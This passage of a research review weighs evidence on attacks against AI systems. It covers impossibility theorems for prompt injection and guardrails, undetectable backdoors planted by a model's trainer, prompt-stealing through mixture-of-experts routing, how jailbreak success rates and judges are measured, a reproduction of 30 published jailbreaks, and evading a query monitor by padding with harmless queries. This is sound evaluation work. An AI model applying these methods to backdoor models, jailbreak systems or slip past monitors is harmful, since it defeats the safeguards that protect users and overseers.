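A "non-zero" probability of success can also be extremely small. A random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the probability for prompt injection is closer to that or to one in ten. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training can't provide a guarantee, not that attackers will compromise every deployment or that training never helps. They add that a second model acting as a guard has the same limitation if it reads the same stream.

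Pant and colleagues go further into the mathematics. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal states and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

> error = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of states. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the observer errs 1% of the time, and the error rate is zero only when TV is exactly 1.

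The overlap is obvious at the model's input, because words such as "the" and "should" appear in both kinds of text. But the model's decisions depend on later states, which also reflect each word's position and context. Pant and colleagues assume that these states overlap too. This assumption is the theorem's most important step, and its support comes from published laboratory experiments in which adding nearly meaningless strings of text to a harmful request made several models comply.

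The proof by Pant and colleagues also covers something slightly different from prompt injection. They prove that nobody can guarantee that a model's decisions about refusals, tools and memory depend on what outside text means, regardless of how an attacker encodes it. An assistant could have this property and still forward private data whenever an email asked it to, as long as the encoding made no difference. It would lack the property if it refused a harmless request because the request arrived in an unusual encoding.

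The theorem does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block outside text from influencing control decisions, or leave those decisions to a program outside the model. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem has nearly the same exceptions. A vendor can therefore build a product that neither theorem covers by changing the system around the model, and a buyer can ask whether it has done so.

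### A proof about hidden backdoors

The proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is much more rigorous and concerns a different attacker, the company that trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to build a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

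Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" has its usual meaning in computer science, that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They give two main constructions, which rest on different assumptions:

| | Digital signatures | Random features |
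|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can see | Only the model's answers to queries | The weights, the architecture and the training data |
| Unproven assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed |
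| What the trainer tampers with | The model itself | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Whether one triggering input reveals others | No | Yes, because the trigger is the same small change each time |

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. In the signature construction, the trainer gives the classifier a checker that tests whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. An inspector who could examine the model's code might still notice the checker, because this construction does not hide it.

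In the random-features construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who could efficiently detect the pattern could also solve lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on. A similar construction for another simple type of network depends on a different hardness assumption.

Here the trainer builds the attack into the model. The trainer can find it with almost no effort because they hold the key, while an inspector faces a hard search. The attack requires a client who lets the attacker train the model. An outsider who can only poison some of the training data can't carry it out, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning would probably remain detectable.

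The stronger construction doesn't cover today's large models. The theorem requires the random first layer to stay unchanged, whereas developers usually start from random weights and adjust them during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The signature backdoor can survive it, because they show how to rewrite any network so that the standard training method no longer changes it.

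The theorem rules out detection, but a client may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. For example, the client can average the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, which cancels triggers up to a chosen size. But a trainer who knows that size can plant a larger trigger.

The result matters most for claims that an attack is absent. Even if a training method guaranteed a classifier with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could deliver a different classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from it, even though every input to it has an adversarial example. A client who only tests the finished model therefore can't rule out this attack. But the proof is not evidence that any real company has planted such a backdoor.

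### The proof that guardrails can always fail

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a far broader claim. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the lead author of the agency's taxonomy of attacks on AI. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his proof in May 2026, and in June NIST announced that some prompt will always get past an AI system's rules, and that it is "just a matter of finding it".

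Vassilev starts with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some set of prompts, and a checker is any algorithm that verifies proofs of statements about them. His proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text and it remains unacceptable.
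2. Choose a number n and consider the statement that no program of n bits or fewer outputs a given prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some blocked prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
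4. The search program has to contain the number n and a fixed amount of other code. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million. For large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output.

This contradiction shows that there are true statements about blocked prompts that no checker can verify. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

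That conclusion doesn't follow from these steps. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the policy would catch it. The prompts also come from the set that the policy already blocks. For example, a bank's assistant might accept 50 approved questions and reject everything else. It would block infinitely many prompts, so every step of the proof would apply to it, but no unapproved prompt would get through.

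Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length, and points out that nobody has the resources to test every string that would fit. That is true, but it affects only defences that depend on such testing, and some defences, such as parameterised queries for databases, do not.

The practical conclusion may still be right for assistants that accept free text. Vassilev's informal arguments for it are stronger than his formal one. He notes that human language is ambiguous and that people can hide a harmful request in a story, a poem or a professional scenario, and he cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. This evidence shows how guardrails have performed so far, but it lacks the certainty of a theorem.

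A narrower result is easier to defend. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an agent may run. If "dangerous" means behavior that some programs have and others don't, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if its designers accept that it will also block harmless ones. The bank's list of approved questions is one such trade-off.

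Vassilev says that his proof gives attackers no recipe, so even on his own reading it concerns only whether attacks exist, and attackers must still find them. His advice in NIST's announcement is to test constantly, update regularly and plan for recovery, so that new attacks become more expensive to find than attackers can afford. This is sensible advice for any vendor of a free-text assistant, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

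### Leaks between users of a shared model

Researchers sometimes run an attack on a system altered to make the attack possible. This kind of evidence falls between an untested argument and an attack on a real product. Two 2024 papers on mixture-of-experts models are good examples.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only some of them. Providers often process several users' requests together as a batch. If each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, one user's tokens can displace another's. The design therefore allows one user's input to change another user's output.

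Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model. The standard version has no limit on tokens per expert and isn't vulnerable, so they added a limit of 38 tokens in a batch of 96. The attacker controlled seven of the eight inputs in the batch and always placed the victim's last. When the victim asked for the sum of 1 and 1, the attack changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1. The attack failed when the victim's input came first, and when each expert could take at least half of the batch. Hayes and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept in a toy setting.

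Eight months later, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could use the same interaction to read a victim's text. The attacker guesses the next token in that text. If the guess is right, it ties with the victim's token for the last place in an expert, and the order of the batch determines which of the two the expert processes. The attacker can see the effect in the model's output. The method recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages completely.

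That success rate applies to a very restricted target. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its router with a vulnerable type, and rounded some of the model's numbers to make ties more likely. Each secret was a single common English word, written in a 27-character alphabet. They also assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model, controlled where each input sat in the batch, and could keep sending queries alongside the same victim's text.

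The work required for the attack also rises steeply with the size of the model. The general form of the attack requires considering 2^(layers × experts) possible routes for each guess. That is 65,536 routes for two layers of eight experts, and 2²⁵⁶, or more than 10⁷⁷, for 32 such layers. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems at present, although they list several ways others might make it more efficient.

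These experiments show that the interaction between users is strong enough to carry a whole message, which the argument from design could not establish alone. They also show that an attack exists in this setting and that a program can find it. Whether the attack would ever be affordable against a commercial service remains open.

Later researchers have mostly looked for other ways to get the same information. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) says the accidental leak exists but is inefficient, and studies models deliberately designed to leak between users. *MoEcho* (2025) infers users' inputs from traces that the experts leave in the hardware. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) also treats the choice of experts as a source of leaks, but calls its contribution mainly theoretical and does not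 cover how an attacker would observe those choices. None of these papers shows that the 2024 attack works on a commercial service, but together they make it more plausible that expert routing is a lasting source of leaks.

### The arithmetic of a chain

An attack that depends on several conditions is less likely than any one of them. For the prompt-stealing attack to work on a commercial service, at least four conditions would have to hold: the service uses a vulnerable router, the attacker has a copy of the model, the attacker can get into the victim's batch, and the attacker can stay there for many queries.

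Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures here are only illustrations. If the conditions are independent, meaning that knowing one holds tells you nothing about the others, their probabilities multiply:

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66
>
> 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

A person might call each condition "likely" in both cases, but the whole chain is likely only in the first. Small differences in judgement about each condition therefore produce a large disagreement about how likely the attack is. A single unlikely condition has an even larger effect, since three conditions at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a probability of about 0.07 for the whole chain.

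Real conditions are rarely independent, so each probability after the first has to be the probability of that condition given that the earlier ones hold. An attacker who has broken into the provider's servers might get the model, the placement and the repeated queries all at once, which makes the probability of the whole chain much higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. For example, a filter may be more likely to catch an email that is forceful enough to steer an assistant.

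If nothing is known about how the conditions depend on each other, their individual probabilities only set limits on the probability that all of them hold. For four conditions at 0.9 each, that probability can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, so the product, 0.66, is near the bottom of the range. For four conditions at 0.7 each, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, so the product, 0.24, depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

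How much protection several defences provide together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If a vendor uses four filters that each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Filters that process the same text and were trained on similar examples are likely to share some failures, so multiplying their miss rates will overstate the protection.

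An attack can also be unlikely to work against any one product but likely to work against at least one of many. If ten unrelated services each have a 0.24 chance of meeting all the conditions, the chance that at least one does is about 94%. A government agency responsible for all ten should therefore expect at least one to be vulnerable, even though a customer of a single service could reasonably regard the attack as unlikely.

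### Acting before anyone has run the attack

People who accept an argument that an attack would work may still disagree about whether to act before anyone has demonstrated it. Those in favour of acting early often cite SHA-1, a hash function that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. Software used these fingerprints to check that nobody had replaced a file. Cryptographers abandoned SHA-1 on theoretical grounds before anyone had produced a collision (two different files with the same fingerprint). Replacing such a widely used function takes a long time, and if they had waited for a collision, they would have had to replace it while attackers could already exploit the flaw.

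The reply is that SHA-1 is a favourable example. People remember it because the warning came true, and they tend to forget warnings that did not. The theory also included an estimate of how much computation a collision would need, which other cryptographers could check, so it addressed whether attackers could find a collision with the computing power available, as well as whether collisions existed. Vassilev's proof and the theorems about prompt injection contain no such estimate. Users of SHA-1 could also switch to another hash function, while language models that read outside text have no drop-in replacement yet.

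The other side cites *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. The paper starts from the familiar point that no number of failed attacks can prove a system secure. Years without an incident therefore don't refute a claim that a system is insecure without a particular defence. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble, and even that doesn't prove the password was safe.

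Herley argues that security advice can only accumulate, because a new attack, or speculation about one, is a reason to add a defence, but no observation is ever a reason to remove one. His example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Each password rule seems reasonable on its own, but a user who followed them all for 100 accounts, with strong random passwords, would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi, which is impossible.

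A serious objection to vague warnings about AI is that nothing could prove them wrong. For example, "An assistant that reads email is insecure" gives no date or conditions. Adding that a "sufficiently motivated" attacker would succeed doesn't help, because anyone can explain a failed attack by saying the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

Herley's own paper supplies two good replies for those who want to act early. First, a claim becomes testable once it states the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. For example, someone could predict that outsiders allowed to email a named assistant will extract a named document within eight weeks, but will fail if a separate program must approve every outgoing message. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong. Second, Herley accepts that an unnecessary defence wastes less if most of the work comes at the start. Moving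 to a new hash function is largely a one-time task, whereas password rules take up users' time every day.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) offers a third reply, that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This approach works well for claims that a system is secure, because one successful attack refutes them and shows what to repair. It doesn't answer Herley's main complaint, because no counterexample can show that a defence was unnecessary.

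Both sides can agree on more than the dispute suggests. Researchers have already run prompt injection attacks on real products, so the remaining question there is mainly how much to spend on defences. For leaks between users, providers can act early with little effort. Hayes and colleagues found that randomising the order of the batch stopped their attack, so a provider whose model uses experts with limited capacity has little reason to wait for a demonstration on its own service. Removing the limit also works, but it wastes computing power on every request.

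Undetectable backdoors are the hardest case because a client can't expect to observe one and so can't wait for evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, using random numbers that the client supplied or could verify. Producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also doesn't help clients who hire the trainer for its expertise, because they have no agreed algorithm to check the work against.

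## Laboratory experiments and attempts to reproduce them

An argument from a system's design can show that an attack is possible, but researchers have to run the attack to find out how often it works. They usually report this as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. Jailbreaks offer the best evidence on how far to trust these rates, because researchers have published dozens and tested many on the same models and requests.

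A typical jailbreak experiment starts with a list of harmful requests. The attack disguises or rewrites each request, and the model replies. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model.

### Requests, models and attempts

An attack's success rate depends on the requests used to test it, some of which may not be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests counted as successes with no attack, so a high rate on this set partly measures how readily a model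 answers ordinary questions.

The choice of model can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time. Under one judge, an attack based on persuasion techniques succeeded for 22% of the requests on Llama 2, 36% on Qwen3 and 100% on Vicuna.

The term "attack success rate" also hides the number of attempts. In most jailbreak papers the denominator is the number of requests, and a request counts as a success if any attempt at it works. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success is

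> 1 attempt: 2%
>
> 10 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%
>
> 100 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

All three figures describe the same attack, so a success rate means little without its attempt budget. Even the average rate per attempt isn't enough to predict the success rate over more attempts. If half the requests have a 4% chance on each attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts the attack will have succeeded for only about 49% of the requests.

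Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks had given one of them many more tries. Generation Exploitation had scored 89% on a version of Llama 2, against 31% for an older attack called GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word. It collected 392 replies to each request and used the most promising one, whereas GCG got a single reply. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

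They then ran their own experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from almost none to a small one, and a small chance per reply adds up over 49 tries.

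Repeating an undisguised request is a strong attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 requests without disguise. With one reply per request, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. With 100 replies per request, at ordinary sampling settings, half succeeded according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the replies were. A new jailbreak that gets 100 attempts per request must beat that rate before its success can be attributed to its disguise.

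Changing the number of replies each attack can collect can also reverse their ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points when the first could collect up to 25 replies and the second only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five replies, the story attack led by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

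### How much the judge changes the rate

The largest differences in the study by Nguyen and colleagues came from the judge. They used three. The first counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies. The third is a language model, Qwen3, which follows a published scoring guide called StrongREJECT and checks whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The rates below are averages over the three target models:

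| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks best of the eight under the first two judges and worst under the third, largely because Vicuna just translated the request back into English in 31 of its 50 final replies. The phrase list counted these replies as successes because they weren't refusals, but they gave the attacker nothing useful.

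The scoring guide looks like the better judge here, though Nguyen and colleagues did not check their Qwen3 version against human labels. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of replies, one of 400 and one of 330. On the first set, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, matched the human labels most often, at 92.3%. The judge based on StrongREJECT matched them 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench, a trained classifier, 88.3%. JADES's lead calls for some caution because the same researchers created both JADES and the first set of replies, although JADES also came first on the second set.

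A judge can agree with people on most replies and still label many failed attacks as successful. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it labeled successful actually were. Its overall success rate would have been about 26%, close to the true 22%, because the real successes it missed partly offset the false ones. Such a judge may be adequate for estimating an average success rate but unreliable for identifying individual successful attacks.

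*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with more than 6,000 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. HarmBench, which had agreed with people 88.3% of the time in Mu's first test, was right only 45% of the time on undisguised requests to one Llama model.

The two studies tested judges on different kinds of reply. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right and left many harmless replies that look harmful. That can't fully explain the difference in results, because Mu's second set also left out refusals. The studies also used different attacks and models, and their annotators may have defined harm differently. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted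 a willing answer as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

Errors by the judge are especially damaging when the attacker has many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies as harmful. After 100 independent replies to each request, the judge will have recorded a success for about 63% of the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for false successes. The size of that correction is uncertain, because the paper's counts of harmful and harmless replies contradict its percentages, and nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had passed as safe.

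Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

> measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly flagged)

In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

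More detailed instructions make judges more consistent. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their judging systems lacked criteria specific to each request. Writing separate guidelines for every request reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%. Consistency helps teams trying to reproduce a result, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were regularly wrong.

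### Rebuilding 30 published attacks

Each published rate depends on so many choices that a second team might easily fail to reproduce it. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (February 2026, revised in July), Fang, Zheng and colleagues tested this on 30 jailbreaks from 26 papers. They had the original code for 22 of the attacks and only the text of the paper for the other eight.

Language models rebuilt each attack. One read the paper and wrote a detailed plan, a second wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the plan line by line and sent it back if anything was missing or different. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. Fang and colleagues then ran each attack under the conditions of one result from the original paper, normally the main result for the most recent GPT model. They matched the requests, the target model, the attack's settings and, where they could, the judge. They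 used GPT-4o as the judge where the original judges had been people.

In ACM's terms, the exercise falls between reproduction and replication. The programs were new, as is typical of replication, but the programmers had consulted the original code in most cases, and the test conditions were deliberately kept the same.

The rebuilt attacks came close to the published rates. The mean difference was +0.26 percentage points, with a range from −16 to +20. Fourteen attacks did better than reported, 14 did worse and two matched exactly, so the errors largely cancelled out in the mean. The mean absolute difference, which ignores direction, was 5.7 points. (Recalculating from the printed rates gives 5.9, because the printed difference doesn't match them for three attacks.) Eighteen attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six differed from it by more than ten.

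Chance makes some of this variation unavoidable. If every request has an 80% chance of success, the success rate measured in a test of 50 requests will differ from 80% by four or five percentage points on average. Fang and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the headline rates in these papers were not invented or the result of one lucky run.

The overall average also doesn't show the effect of having the code. The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone averaged 4.5 points below the published rates, while the other 22 averaged 2 points above them. Fang and colleagues tested the effect more directly by rebuilding five attacks with and without the code, and found that access to it raised the average success rate by about 20 points. The gain was about 5 points for the simplest attacks and almost 49 for an elaborate one called GTA, which reached 100% with the code and about half that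 without it. A team that had only the GTA paper might have concluded that the published rate was exaggerated. When a team working from text alone gets a lower rate, missing details are a plausible explanation, which is one reason for conferences to review artifacts as well as papers.

### Selection and one-sided repair

The choice of papers limits what the close agreement can show. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on one of two public sets of requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and covered only text attacks that don't need access to the model's internals. Attacks tested on a standard public set are probably easier to rebuild than attacks tested on private requests or unusual targets. The agreement therefore doesn't extend to jailbreak research as a whole, and still less to other kinds of attack.

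The second is a repair step used only for attacks that fell short of the published rate. If a rebuilt attack was more than 10 points below that rate, a more capable coding agent looked for the cause and patched the program once. Fang and colleagues kept the patched version unless it did worse. Six attacks went through this step, and five improved. Attacks that exceeded the published rate were not checked in this way, although four did so by more than 13 points.

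Before the repair, the six attacks had fallen short by 16.2 points on average. Restoring those gaps would move the mean difference for all 30 attacks from +0.26 to roughly −2 points, and the mean absolute difference from just under 6 points to about 7.5. The agreement would still be fairly good, but the near-zero mean is partly due to the repair.

There is a reasonable case for the repair. Programming mistakes usually make an attack weaker, so a large shortfall is a sign of a mistake, and the project mainly aimed to build a library of working attacks for testing models. But the repair biases the project as a test of the original papers, because the team knew the published rates and revised its attacks only when they fell short. A rebuilt attack that exceeds the published rate may also differ from the original. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest excess, 20 points, partly to better handling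 of retries, so that rebuilt attack was probably slightly better than the published one. A stricter design would investigate large differences in both directions, or finalize the program before anyone compared the rates.

Matching a published rate that is close to 100% is also weak evidence that the program is faithful, because many different attacks could reach that rate. Half of the 30 published rates were above 90%. Fang and colleagues recognised this problem and compared four of their programs with the original code by hand. They scored each program's fidelity from 12 to 16 out of 16 and found no change to the central mechanism of any attack.

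### The same attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues next ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o, but 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Individual attacks varied far more than these averages:

| Attack | Original target | Published rate | Rebuilt, original conditions | On another model |
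|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 0% on GPT-5.1 |
| AIM | GPT-4 | 94% | 88% | 0% on GPT-5.1 |
| EquaCode | GPT-4o | 87% | 96% | 2% on GPT-OSS-120B |
| JAIL-CON-CIT | GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 94% on GPT-5.1, 0% on GPT-OSS-120B |
| Mousetrap | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 88% | 82% on GPT-OSS-120B |

All five are successful reproductions under the matched-setting test, which checks whether the original report was accurate. But the ten-model figures show that an accurate report can be a very poor guide to how an attack performs on another model, even one from the same company. A developer using GPT-5.1 would learn nothing from the published rate for TAP, but would be right to worry about JAIL-CON-CIT.

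They also show that a model's average can mislead. GPT-OSS-120B resisted half of the attacks completely and looks by far the safest of the ten, but Mousetrap still succeeded against it on 82% of requests. An attacker who can choose the method will choose Mousetrap, so for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the highest rate in its row matters more than the mean.

The approach that worked best depended on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the model's replies averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variations. On GPT-5.1, the first approach averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%.

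These comparisons are fairer than comparisons between separate papers, but they are not perfectly controlled. GPT-4o may make different mistakes when judging different models, and one of the models it judged was itself. The attacks also kept the attempt budgets from their original papers. When Fang and colleagues plotted success against the amount of text processed per request, GTA and an attack called PAIR had high success rates but processed a lot of text, while several others did nearly as well with much less. A difference as large as that between 94% and 0% is unlikely to come from judging errors alone, but a gap of ten points could.

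### What a reproduced number leaves open

A team that reproduces a result under its original conditions uses the same model, requests and judge. The reproduction therefore repeats any flaws in them and doesn't test whether the result holds under other conditions. If a team repeated the translation attack and again counted refusal phrases, it would probably get close to 96% again, and most of the "successes" could again be translations of the request. The team would have reproduced the result correctly, but the claim that the attack gets harmful help from the model would still be wrong.

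The original conditions also leave out most of what surrounds a model in a product. A laboratory attacker can usually send as many requests as the budget allows without losing an account, and often faces no defences like those in the email contest. A reproduced jailbreak rate is therefore best treated as evidence about one model under test conditions, and claims about a product or a real attacker need separate evidence.

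### Whether attacks get off too lightly

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that reviewers judge attacks less strictly than defences. In their account, a new defence must withstand attackers who know everything about it and can query the model without limit, including attackers with methods that nobody has invented yet, while a new attack may assume that kind of access. They wrote mainly about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them, but they expected research on jailbreaks and prompt injection to repeat the pattern.

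Eykholt and colleagues' main example is an attack, published at a leading security conference in 2023, on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open a patient's file and makes other requests to disguise the real one. The attack assumes that this person knows the detection model's internal details and at least part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get the model, which the IT department presumably controls. An accomplice in that department could bypass the detector altogether.

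They also estimate how much of the log the attacker could know. The partial-knowledge version of the attack uses 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 entries, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 in a week. The comparison is rough, since one patient can generate many entries and staff also see what their colleagues do, but a better estimate would be unlikely to close such a wide gap.

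Eykholt and colleagues added a simple monitor to an image classifier to show what attack papers overlook. Searching for an adversarial example usually takes a series of nearly identical queries, and the monitor raised an alarm when a query closely resembled a recent one. On a model already trained to resist adversarial examples, one common attack succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor and in seven with it.

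The same experiment also shows why reviewers are strict about defences. The monitor stored only the last 50 queries, so Eykholt and colleagues let the attacker insert harmless queries between the suspicious ones. The attacker then succeeded more often, and almost every time with enough harmless queries. A paper that had tested the monitor only against the original attack would have given a false impression of safety. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries take the attacker time and money, and that an attacker who underestimates how many queries the monitor stores will set off the alarm.

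Their statistical evidence for unequal treatment is thin. They counted 21 attack papers and four defence papers on adversarial examples at two major security conferences in 2023. Without knowing how many of each were submitted, we can't tell whether reviewers favour attacks, more people write about attacks, or working defences are rare. They also describe two defence papers that another conference rejected in 2020. Reviewers of one paper wanted tests against attacks designed for its defence. The authors had already run some, and when they asked how to design better ones, they got no answer. This supports the complaint that reviewers sometimes reject a defence without naming an attack that would break it, but two cases can't show how common that is.

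The case for the looser standard starts from the fact that one example can prove an attack is possible, but no number of failed attacks can prove that none is. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are strict about comparing rates, exempt tests that serve as an "existence proof" from their criticism. Mistakes also have different consequences, since an impractical attack wastes some of defenders' effort, while trusting a defence that doesn't work may lead people to expose data they would otherwise have protected. Reviewers have further reason to be suspicious of defences because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that most proposed defences against adversarial examples relied on a property that attackers could easily get around.

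Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge the logical argument but reply that it ignores real constraints on attackers. Their reply is persuasive for papers that claim more than that an attack exists. The hospital paper had shown that an attack exists for someone with the model and the log. To present this as a realistic danger from a nurse, the paper also needed evidence that a nurse could get both. Similarly, one harmful reply shows that a jailbreak can work, but a claimed 90% success rate needs a sound judge and a stated budget, and a claim to beat earlier attacks needs equal budgets.

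Defences should be judged the same way. A paper that claims only to make an attack slower or easier to notice should have to show by how much, and reviewers shouldn't reject it because a determined attacker could eventually succeed. A claim to stop an attack altogether is harder to support, and it needs more evidence than the attack failing in every one of the paper's own tests.

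## Failed attacks and claims that a system is secure

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, so a defender must show that there is none. Testing alone can't show this, although some failed attacks are much better evidence of security than others.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

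> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 failures the bound is 5.8%. This is not an estimate of the success rate, which may be zero. It means that an attack with a 5.8% success rate would still fail 50 times in a row in one test out of twenty. Stricter limits need many more attempts:

| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all failing |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

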